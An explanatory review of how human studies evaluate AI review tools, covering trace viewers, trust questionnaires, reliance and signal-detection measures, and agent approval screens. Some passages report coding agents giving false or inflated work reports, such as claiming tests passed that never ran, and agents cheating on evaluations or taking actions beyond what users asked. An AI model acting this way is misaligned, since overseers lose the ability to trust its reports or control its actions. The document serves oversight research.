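# Human studies of AI review and explanation tools: clicks, trust ratings and decision quality

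## AI review tools, the explanations they give and the people who use them

An AI review tool is software that helps a person find, read or judge evidence about an AI system's work. That person, the reviewer, must decide whether an output or action is acceptable, such as whether to merge a code change or trust the result of an experiment. Some review tools search or condense the record of what the system did. Others criticise an answer or give reasons for a recommendation. Developers can score a tool on labelled data without having anyone use it. But a review tool is useful only if it changes what a person notices and decides, so researchers also ask people to use the tools and record what they click, how much they trust the tool and whether they make better decisions.

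The need for review tools is clearest with AI agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and chooses its own steps until it finishes a task. Its trace records those steps, including the tool calls, their results and the agent's running commentary. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined one run in which an agent had to turn a machine learning research brief into a finished paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and handed work to 79 sub-agents. Together they generated about 13 million tokens (word fragments), 89% of them from the sub-agents. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take around 650 hours. Someone still has to accept or reject the paper, and a polished manuscript can hide invented data and false citations.

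Evaluators face the same problem on a larger scale. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had over a thousand very long traces to review in its investigation of a single incident, and it delegated much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built an AI reviewer to help it find out how often models cheat on its tests, because it judged that people could not read every trace.

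### What the tools do with a trace

The simplest review tool is a trace viewer, which displays an agent's steps for the reviewer to scroll and filter. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built one, *AgentGUI*, for people who run many agents at once. It separates each agent's reasoning from its tool calls and draws a timeline of where the time went, but the reviewer still has to read the steps.

Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs, automates part of the reading. It runs *scanners*, which UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* defines as functions that take a specific input from a trace and turn it into a legible result. There are scanners for refusals, for signs that the model has detected that it is being evaluated, and for attempts to call tools that do not exist. Some scanners only match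 words, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) show in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that word matching can miss refusals. Their agents had done unexpectedly badly on 40 computer-security challenges, and a few traces suggested that the agents were refusing to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals, but reading by hand found others that contained none of those words.

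The alternative is to have a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) answer a question about each trace. In Scout, the reviewer then sees an answer and an explanation, with references to particular messages. Clicking a reference opens the message, as Meridian Labs' *Workflow* describes. Developers can also compare a scanner's answers with labels people assigned to the same traces.

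Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, analyses whole collections of traces. The user asks a coding agent a question, and the agent writes a short program called an analysis plan. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a database query picks out 100 traces, and a language model reads each one and writes a sentence or two about any mistakes. A second query gathers these summaries, and another model sorts them into five to ten categories. The user can inspect the plan and can choose to approve each step in which a model reads text before that step runs.

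Docent's agent can also write a report that cites the runs behind each claim, but Transluce notes that each step can cite only its direct inputs. In the example above, the final categories can cite the summaries but not the original messages, so a reviewer who wants to see the mistake itself has to go back a step. Transluce also advises users not to ask a model to confirm a hunch, because a model asked to compare two traces will probably report a difference even if no valid one exists.

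### The forms an explanation takes

An explanation is text, highlighting or another display that a tool presents as the reason for an AI output or action. It is often a few lines next to a verdict. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a Scout scanner that checks whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its final answer. The scanner returns a label, a confidence rating of high, medium or low, one-sentence summaries of the reasoning and the answer, and a brief justification.

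Other tools produce a checklist. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that splits a task into criteria, gathers evidence from the trace and the files, judges each criterion and writes an audit report. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a screen that marked satisfied requirements with green ticks. The ticks made the screen easier to scan, but the researchers suspect that incorrect ticks helped make people more confident.

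Confidence figures need care because several different quantities go by that name. Transect, an open-source package by Pilditch and colleagues, labels phases of a run and links every label to its place in the trace. Depending on the settings, a label comes with the model's stated confidence, the stability of its answer over repeated passes, or the agreement among several models. Models can agree because they all make the same mistake. Pilditch and colleagues point out that stability and agreement bear on reliability but cannot establish that a label is correct, which would take a comparison with something like an expert's validated judgement.

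### What agents' own summaries contain

The explanation that reviewers of coding agents see most often is the agent's own message reporting what it has done, rather than anything from a review tool. Several studies from 2026 compared these messages with the agents' traces.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions by real developers. Across 5,115 sessions, the final report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Leaving actions out is not a fault in itself, since a report that listed every action would be as long as the trace. The problem is unsupported claims, such as "All tests pass" in the report on a session where the agent had searched the text of the test files but never run a test.

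*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information is missing from coding agents' brief reports. A language model answered 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, using different materials. It scored 92.7% with the full record, 73.6% with everything visible in the terminal, and 52.0% with the agent's reports alone. Even at the end of 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, it scored 34.8 points lower with the reports than with the full record. In one case the agent had worked out that, with certain user models, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports did not convey this. More often, the report mentioned the matter but gave too little detail to answer a question about it. Since a model answered the questions, the 52.0% describes what the reports contain, and a developer might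 learn less from them if in a hurry or fill in more if familiar with the code.

Some reports are also wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand against the preceding record and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also classified 339 claims from cases where the agent backed down after a user objected, and 69.3% of these claims overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the code repository.

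Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling of success in 1.8% of transcripts from the same collection, a far lower figure. The two numbers are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted every report with even one claim that went beyond the evidence, however minor, while the Transluce figure covers only cases that an AI judge rated severe. Reviewers can therefore expect small inaccuracies, but serious ones are rare enough that they could easily stop looking for them.

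### Why a tool's accuracy does not settle its value

Yang and colleagues then built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the trace. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Those are good scores, but the researchers computed them against their own annotations, with no reviewer involved. If a reviewer followed up only half of the correct alarms, the detector would help them find about 43% of the unfaithful claims. If the reviewer also stopped checking reports that raised no alarm, the 13% of unfaithful claims that the detector misses would be more likely to go unnoticed than before it was introduced.

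A tool with mediocre accuracy may still help if it directs people to the right part of the trace, where they can check the evidence themselves. But complete evidence may help nobody. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that a formally traceable log can be unusable for a person who has to review it in real time.

Errors can remain even when people check an AI review tool's work, depending on the stage at which they check it. At CAISI, people checked each case of successful cheating that the agency reported. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch cheating that the tool missed, and CAISI acknowledges that such cases may remain.

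### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of methods for explaining machine-learning models by how closely they match real use. The scheme also applies to review tools.

In *functionally grounded* evaluation, researchers measure a formal stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as how few variables it uses, without involving people. This is inexpensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated. It can also suit immature methods and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. The scores of Yang and colleagues' detector fall into this category.

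*Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and predict the model's output. Laypeople can often do these tasks, so researchers can afford many participants and control the conditions closely.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses, and researchers measure the quality of those diagnoses. This kind of evaluation requires the most resources and gives the most direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well people do with explanations written by other people.

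They also insisted that the levels should inform one another, and review tools fall short here. Agreement with labelled data is a good stand-in for usefulness only if tools that score higher also lead to better decisions, and testing that requires experiments with people.

### The vocabulary of experiments

Suppose researchers want to know whether a summary helps reviewers catch false claims of success. They show some reviewers the trace alone and others the trace with the summary. Each version is a *condition*. The reviewers who see the trace alone are the *control group*, and their results show how well reviewers do without the summary. In *random assignment*, researchers assign reviewers to the conditions by chance. This tends to even out skill and experience between the groups, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the summary.

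In a *between-subjects* experiment, each participant is in only one condition. Nothing they learn in one condition can affect their work in another, but people vary a great deal, so the groups must be large to reveal a modest effect. In a *within-subjects* experiment, each participant uses every condition, and researchers compare each person's results across conditions. This design needs fewer people but more care over the order in which they use the conditions. Zhao and colleagues had eight participants, who each answered questions about one trace in AgentGUI and another in an existing viewer. The two traces came from different tasks so that remembering one would not help with the other, and half the participants started with AgentGUI so that practice would not favour either tool.

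*Ground truth* is the correct answer against which researchers score a decision. It may come from a test, an expert's judgement or a planted error, which is a fault researchers insert deliberately. Without ground truth, a study can show that a tool changed people's decisions, but not that it improved them.

### From evidence to outcome

A review tool's output is useful only if the reviewer opens the evidence, believes the tool and makes a decision that improves the outcome. For the agent that reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place, a tool might flag the word and link it to the record of the delivery. The reviewer then has to open and understand that record, trust the flag over the agent's confident message and 225 passed tests, and send the work back. The changes have to reach the right repository, and the whole process has to save more time and money than it takes.

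Any step between the tool's explanation and the reviewer's decision can fail, and a reviewer can also skip a step. Someone who believes every flag without opening anything will decide well as long as the tool is right, so a study that looked only at decisions on correct flags would miss the danger that this person will accept wrong flags too. Whether high trust is good or bad depends on whether the tool deserved it in the case at hand.

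Evidence about outcomes also has gaps. Transluce introduced Docent with an example in which agents working on a set of computer tasks kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Docent revealed the problem, and installing the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. But there was no control group, so we can't tell whether people reading the same traces in a plain viewer would have found the missing packages just as quickly.

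## What clicks, trust ratings and decisions measure

Clicks, trust ratings and decisions often lead to different conclusions about a tool, and a tool can do well on one of these measures while making the reviewing worse.

### Clicks

The click-through rate is the share of cases in which a reviewer opens a link or piece of evidence that the tool offered:

click-through rate = cases in which the reviewer opened the evidence ÷ cases in which the tool offered it

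A click-through rate depends on its denominator. Suppose a tool gives verdicts on 100 outputs, 60 of the verdicts include a link to the trace, and the reviewer follows 30 of those links. The click-through rate is 50%. Dividing by all 100 outputs would give 30% and make the reviewer look less diligent, even though 40 verdicts had no link to click. If each of the 60 verdicts had three links and the researchers divided by links instead of verdicts, the same 30 clicks would give 17%.

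Even a correctly calculated rate is hard to interpret. A reviewer may open the trace out of care, or because the summary was confusing or left out something important. A better summary could therefore lower the rate without making anyone less careful. Researchers can ask people why they clicked. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains a checklist of six reasons for requesting an explanation, including surprise and wanting to know what the AI had just done or check one's own understanding. But filling in a form after every click is tedious and might discourage clicking, so the checklist suits a laboratory study better than everyday work.

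Comparing how often reviewers open the evidence for wrong and right outputs is more informative than the overall rate. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and each opens the evidence for 40. The first opens it for 8 of the wrong outputs and 32 of the right ones, which is 40% of each, so this reviewer's clicks are unrelated to where the errors are. The second opens it for 16 of the wrong outputs (80%) and 24 of the right ones (30%), so this reviewer checks wrong outputs more often than right ones.

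This comparison requires knowing which outputs are wrong. It can also make reviewers look better than they are if the tool flagged most of the wrong outputs, because they may have just followed the flags. Clicks on errors that the tool missed are better evidence of the reviewer's own judgement. A reviewer can also open a trace without finding the fault in it, so experiments are needed to test whether people who click more also check better.

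A log that adds clicks on explanations to clicks on evidence mixes two different kinds of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use an AI system's advice, its explanation and the underlying evidence. People who made more use of the explanations rated their own reliance on the AI slightly higher, while people who made more use of the evidence rated it lower. These are correlations, so the evidence may have made people wary of the AI, or people who were already wary may have looked at more of it.

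### Trust questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking about it. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the best-known questionnaires in 2000. Participants rate 12 statements about an automated system on a seven-point scale. Some express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and others express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" or "I am wary of the system".

Hoffman and colleagues assembled a shorter scale for AI systems that explain themselves, taking most of the items from an earlier study of cruise control. *Features of Explainability* (2022) lists the eight statements as worded for users of an app, including "The outputs of the app are very predictable" and "I like using the system for decision making". One statement, "I am wary of the app", is reverse-scored, so agreement lowers the total.

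A higher score on this scale is not always better. One item includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A reviewer who knows that a tool is right nine times out of ten should disagree, and that accurate answer lowers their score. Other items concern speed and whether the tool outperforms a novice, so two people with the same average score may hold different views of it.

Researchers often defend such scales by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Hoffman and colleagues found high values for the trust scales they reviewed. But a scale can have a high alpha and still measure something other than trust, such as a general liking for the product.

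Hoffman and colleagues went further with a separate questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations. They asked 35 people at a research meeting whether each statement in it was necessary, and dropped one that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then used the questionnaire to rate good explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control, and deliberately bad ones with irrelevant details and some mistakes. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few raters the difference was only marginally significant, meaning that chance could explain it more easily than researchers normally accept. This is some evidence that the questionnaire can distinguish good explanations from very poor ones, but the test did not measure whether satisfied people also make better decisions.

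Another problem is that the scales Hoffman and colleagues reviewed treat trust as a fixed state. Researchers measure it once, after participants have finished their tasks, so the score cannot show when trust changed. Hoffman and colleagues recommended asking repeatedly, because trust can break down quickly after a conspicuous error and is hard to restore.

### Trust, trustworthiness and behaviour

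Trust is a person's attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Trustworthiness is how far the tool deserves that attitude on a particular kind of task. Reliance is what the person does. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

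An average trust rating of six out of seven would be reasonable for a tool that is right 95% of the time but worryingly high for one that is right 60% of the time. Trust ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who rated their reliance on the AI higher followed its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation between participants in how often they followed it.

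An early experiment shows how much the two can differ. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to imagine that they ran a company's social media pages and had to label tweets as offensive or not. The 286 participants in the analysis each labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing the verdicts of a classifier (an AI system that sorts items into categories).

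The study's nine conditions combined three levels of classifier accuracy (97%, 76% or 3%) with three types of explanation (highlighting the words that had most influenced the verdict, highlighting random words, or no explanation). Participants then completed a 19-item trust questionnaire. The researchers measured "observed trust" as the share of opportunities in which participants changed a correct label to match a wrong verdict.

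With the 97% classifier, people reported the most trust when they saw no explanation, an average of 3.0 compared with 2.7 for either kind of highlighting. Yet when the classifier was wrong, people who saw no explanation switched to its verdict at only 6% of the opportunities, compared with 17% with random highlighting and 36% with genuine highlighting. When it was right, they switched at 26% of the opportunities without an explanation and 32% with genuine highlighting. People who saw genuine highlighting therefore switched about as often when the classifier was wrong as when it was right.

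These percentages rest on very few decisions. Each condition had about 32 people, and the classifier was so accurate that it gave each person only about one wrong answer to follow. The 36% is therefore perhaps a dozen people, and the 6% perhaps two. Papenmeier and colleagues called their observed measure ambiguous and wanted further validation. The results for the 76% classifier are more reliable because it made three or four mistakes in each set of tweets. Random highlighting lowered reported trust in it from 2.6 to 2.2, but people followed its mistakes 11% to 13% of the time whichever display they saw.

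The 3% classifier also revealed a weakness in the questionnaire. It was essentially the 97% classifier trained on reversed labels, so anyone who always chose the opposite of its verdict would have been right 97% of the time. The two were equally predictable, but people who saw genuine highlighting gave the 97% classifier an average predictability rating of 3.0 and the 3% classifier 2.0. Participants seem to have rated predictability by how often the classifier was right.

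### Errors, accuracy and cost

A reviewer who must accept or reject an item can make two kinds of mistakes. Accepting a faulty item is a missed error, and rejecting a good one is a wrongful rejection. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, so both kinds of mistakes lower it equally.

Overall accuracy can rise even when a reviewer misses more faulty items. For example, suppose a reviewer judges 100 items, of which 20 are faulty. Without a tool, the reviewer catches 10 of the faulty items and wrongly rejects 8 good ones. With the tool, the reviewer catches 6 and wrongly rejects 2. Accuracy rises from 82% to 84%, although four more faulty items get through. Accuracy is also a weak test here because faults are uncommon. Someone who accepted every item without looking would score 80%.

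Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell one kind of thing from another, separates the reviewer's ability from their readiness to reject. Let H be the share of bad items that the reviewer rejects and F the share of good items that the reviewer rejects. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The measure d' shows how well the reviewer tells bad items from good ones, and it is 0 when they reject both equally often. The measure c is positive for a reviewer who tends to accept and negative for one who tends to reject.

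| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items caught, of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Missed errors | 10 | 14 |
| Good items wrongly rejected, of 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 84% |
| H | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| d' | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| c | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 and a wrongful rejection 1 | 208 | 282 |

With the tool, the reviewer is slightly better at telling bad items from good ones but much more reluctant to reject anything. At this higher sensitivity (d'), the reviewer could have caught 10 faulty items, as before, while wrongly rejecting about 6 good ones instead of 8. The tool may therefore contain useful information, but it also makes people too willing to accept items, which is the problem its developers face.

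Whether the tool does harm overall depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a wrongful rejection. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the total harm rises from 208 (10 × 20 + 8) without the tool to 282 (14 × 20 + 2) with it. The totals are equal when a miss is 1.5 times as bad, and above that ratio the reviewer does better without the tool. A missed security hole in a code change could easily be far above that ratio, whereas in a first sift of job applications the employer might care more about good candidates turned away.

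The formulas assume that bad and good items vary equally in how suspicious they look to the reviewer. They also break down when a reviewer catches every fault or none, because z is then infinite. Researchers avoid this by adjusting the counts slightly, but the adjustment can change the result noticeably when a study includes only a few faulty items.

### Reliance on right and wrong advice

Many studies describe decisions in terms of reliance on the AI. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define the two standard measures as follows:

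overreliance = wrong AI answers with which the person agreed ÷ all wrong AI answers

underreliance = right AI answers with which the person disagreed ÷ all right AI answers

When a reviewer judges an agent's output directly, overreliance is the rate of missed errors and underreliance is the rate of wrongful rejections. A review tool adds a second AI system to rely on. If the tool wrongly flags good work and the reviewer rejects that work, the reviewer has relied too much on the tool and too little on the agent. Researchers therefore need to specify which system their figures refer to.

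People can also agree with an AI by coincidence. Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Participants who saw the AI's prediction and evidence for it agreed with 74% of its wrong answers. In two other conditions, the researchers hid the prediction and showed only evidence calculated by the model. Participants still gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% and 54% of the time. The evidence may have misled them, but some would probably have made the same mistake without it.

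Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by asking for two answers. The participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and decides again. The researchers set aside cases where the first answer and the advice agreed, since nobody can tell what the person relied on, and calculate two measures from the rest:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right answer ÷ cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

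relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a person who got 1 on both would take all the good advice and ignore all the bad.

The researchers tried the measures on 199 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's advice, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Highlighting the words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average trust rating was practically the same in both groups, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have found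 no real difference between them.

In Schemmer and colleagues' study, people in the group without highlighting mostly stuck to their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. They kept 71.9% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, so they followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they followed right advice only 29.6% of the time. These similar rates make it doubtful that the group's high self-reliance was a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues thought. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two measures by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people cannot tell right advice from wrong. For the hotel reviews, the ratio is about 1.05 without highlighting and 1.27 with it, so the highlighting may have helped a little, but from a very low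 base.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also shows how an overall rate can mislead. In this 2026 experiment, adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, and this effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the AI is usually right, following it more often, whether or not it is right in a given case, raises the overall rate even if people are no better at spotting its mistakes.

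Asking for a first answer can also distort the measurement, because someone who has already worked through a case may judge advice more critically than someone who sees it immediately, or may become attached to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this attachment contributed to the low AI reliance in their experiment. Reviewers at work often see the agent's message before they have formed an opinion, so the two-answer method may underestimate how much they overrely on it.

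### Confidence

Some studies also ask people how sure they are of each decision. The Brier score compares these statements with the results:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. A reviewer who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong.

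Le and colleagues used this score in their house-price experiment. Participants who saw evidence for and against all three price ranges averaged 0.27, significantly better than the 0.29 for those who saw the AI's prediction with evidence for it and the 0.30 for those who saw that evidence without the prediction. But anyone who declared 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than the average in all three conditions. The questions were unusually tricky because the experiment was designed so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

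The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it cannot show on its own whether a tool has made people's confidence more realistic. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time and always claims 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A badly overconfident reviewer who is right 80% of the time but always claims to be certain scores 0.20, which is slightly better because lower scores are better. To measure calibration, researchers have to group decisions by stated confidence and check how many in each group were correct.

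### Inconsistent and unvalidated measures

Reviews of the research have found little agreement about which of these measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. Ten used overall rates of overreliance and underreliance, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

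The schemes can give the same decision opposite-sounding names. When a person starts with a wrong answer, receives right advice and follows it, this counts as "appropriate reliance" under the first scheme, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. If the person, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, the case counts as overreliance under the first scheme, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out.

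Thirteen of the studies measured overreliance (how often people accepted wrong advice), but only eight measured underreliance (how often they rejected right advice). At least five therefore measured overreliance alone, and on that measure a tool that made people reject everything would get a perfect score. Studies that publish how many good and bad items people accepted and rejected avoid much of this problem, because readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

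Trust questionnaires vary just as much. *EXMOS* (2024) credits its trust scale to Hoffman and colleagues but uses four questions, one of which asks whether the system is both reliable and safe, so participants can't answer yes to one and no to the other. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) built its trust scale from the satisfaction questionnaire, so its trust score includes how satisfied people were and how well they felt they understood. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) adapted an 11-item scale about trust in automation but lost one item, "The explanation provides security", to a technical error. That item concerns trust in the explanation, not in the system that produced it.

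People do not always answer questions about trust consistently. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) asked participants how much they trusted two imaginary autonomous systems, once with a single question and once with a longer questionnaire. Of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks, 27 gave answers that differed by at least two points out of ten, and Winikoff excluded them. Excluding them makes the remaining data more consistent, but when about a fifth of attentive participants give conflicting answers, the questions may be as much at fault as the participants.

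The same confusion affects measures of explanations. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies with users and reported competing definitions, no agreed framework and little guidance on what to measure in which setting. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) collected people's ratings of explanations from ten question-answering systems and found that the ratings correlated poorly with the automatic scores researchers use to rank such systems. Ratings are not a safe substitute for measuring decisions either. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which they cite, people preferred and trusted one system but performed significantly better with another.

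There is also little evidence on how well these measures work with professional reviewers. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, the participants were laypeople or online workers, and about half of the studies listed this as a limitation. Seven used a simulated AI.

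## How a between-subjects experiment works: approval screens for AI agents

Many AI agents pause before a consequential action and ask a person to allow it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this *runtime approval*. In the simplest version, the person can only allow or deny the action, but some products also let them change its details or attach comments. An approval screen is a small review tool because it shows the reviewer evidence about what the agent is going to do, and the reviewer accepts or rejects the action.

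Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied a weakness of these screens. A prompt usually shows only the next action, which may look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier and connects the steps. For example, an agent may ask to send an approved recipient a file that it assembled several steps earlier from data the user had said must never be sent out.

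The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Everyone made 12 decisions about requests from a fixed set of scenarios, in which half the requests were unsafe. The plainest screen was an ordinary prompt for the next action. An intermediate screen still lacked the full evidence. The third was a chronological log of the relevant history. The fourth was the researchers' own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It restates what the user wanted, shows the exact action awaiting approval and what that action would cause in combination with the earlier steps, and lets the reviewer check each claim against the evidence.

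### One screen per person

Each volunteer uses only one screen, so someone who learns from the ledger that the danger can lie in earlier steps cannot apply that lesson to another screen. Researchers can also use the same scenarios on every screen, because nobody has to judge a scenario twice.

A between-subjects experiment needs more participants than one in which each person uses every interface. In the permission study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people each did three comparison tasks with one interface and three with another, so each interface had 16 users. A between-subjects experiment would have needed 32 people to have 16 users per interface, and even more to be as precise.

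Because each person uses only one screen, researchers are also limited in what they can learn about individuals. The results can show that people using the ledger made fewer mistakes on average than people using the log, but not how many people the ledger helped. Some might have done worse with it than they would have with the log, and researchers couldn't tell from the averages.

### What random assignment contributes

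Random assignment is meant to ensure that the groups would have performed alike on the same screen. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, defines "random" as meaning that each participant has a known probability of entering each group and that chance determines the assignment, so nobody can predict it. Alternating between groups or assigning people by date of birth is not random. If the first 20 volunteers had received the plain prompt and the last 20 the ledger, a post in a computer-security forum halfway through recruitment could have filled the ledger group with experts. Random assignment also lets researchers use probability theory to calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

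Hossain and colleagues write that participants were assigned to screens, but they do not say that the assignment was random. The equal group sizes do not show whether it was. If a computer had drawn a screen independently for each of the 80 people, four groups of exactly 20 would have come up about once in 700 experiments. The researchers may have randomised in blocks, for example by giving each screen to two people in every eight, which is a sound method. They may also have filled the groups in order, or kept recruiting until each had 20 usable participants. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that many medical trials had nearly equal groups but did not mention blocking, and suggests incomplete reporting and manipulation as possible explanations. Nothing here suggests manipulation, but without a description of the method, the differences between screens are weaker evidence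 of cause and effect than they would be in a clearly randomised experiment.

Even proper randomisation does not produce identical groups. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* (Saint-Mont, 2015) argues that it typically leaves a considerable imbalance in small and medium-sized samples. Suppose half of all volunteers are careful readers. Two random groups of 20 would differ by four or more careful readers in about 27% of experiments. With 114 people in each group, an imbalance at least as large in proportion would occur in about 0.3% of experiments. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* argues that randomisation balances groups only in the long run, and that chance imbalances are no sign that it failed. A correctly calculated interval already allows for them. Saint-Mont's point is therefore more a reason to expect very uncertain results from groups of 20 than an argument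 against randomising.

Random assignment can also break down partway through a study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent during a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, every action needed the participant's approval. In another, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The policy group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

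Yan assigned participants at random at first, but the policy group ended up small, so Yan put all later recruits in it. Those people might have differed from the earlier ones, so Yan repeated the analysis without them. In the full sample, the policy group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the seven excessive actions than the group asked to approve every action. Among only the participants assigned at random, the gap was 25.0 points, so the late recruits did not cause it.

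### Separating information from organisation

People who used the ledger approved far fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the plain prompt. That comparison cannot show whether the ledger's design helped, because ledger users also saw much more information. A plain list of the same facts might have worked as well.

The chronological log controls for this. It contains the same evidence as the ledger in a different arrangement, so a difference in results between the two groups cannot come from one group having facts that the other lacked. Researchers call such a condition an information-matched control. Comparing the plain prompt with the log shows the effect of having the evidence, and comparing the log with the ledger shows the effect of organising it.

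The log and the ledger contain the same facts, but reviewers using the log have to work out for themselves that the file contains forbidden data, while those using the ledger are told. The ledger also restates the user's wishes and uses a different layout, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. The ledger's statements about consequences were always correct, so a volunteer who believed them without checking would have done well. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but mistaken statement could mislead reviewers, and propose an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

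Yan's study had no such control. The policy group differed from the others in when people made decisions, how many actions each decision covered and how many prompts they saw, so the experiment shows that the whole arrangement performed worse but not why.

In Yan's data, when a prompt for an excessive action appeared, people in the policy group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. But people in the policy group saw a prompt only if they had earlier chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Someone who had chosen "never" for private data got no prompts about it, so the most restrictive choices are missing from the 66.8%. Because participants' own choices determined which decisions entered this comparison, random assignment no longer guarantees that it is fair. Yan therefore treats the difference as an association.

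### The results

| | Plain prompt | Intermediate screen | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
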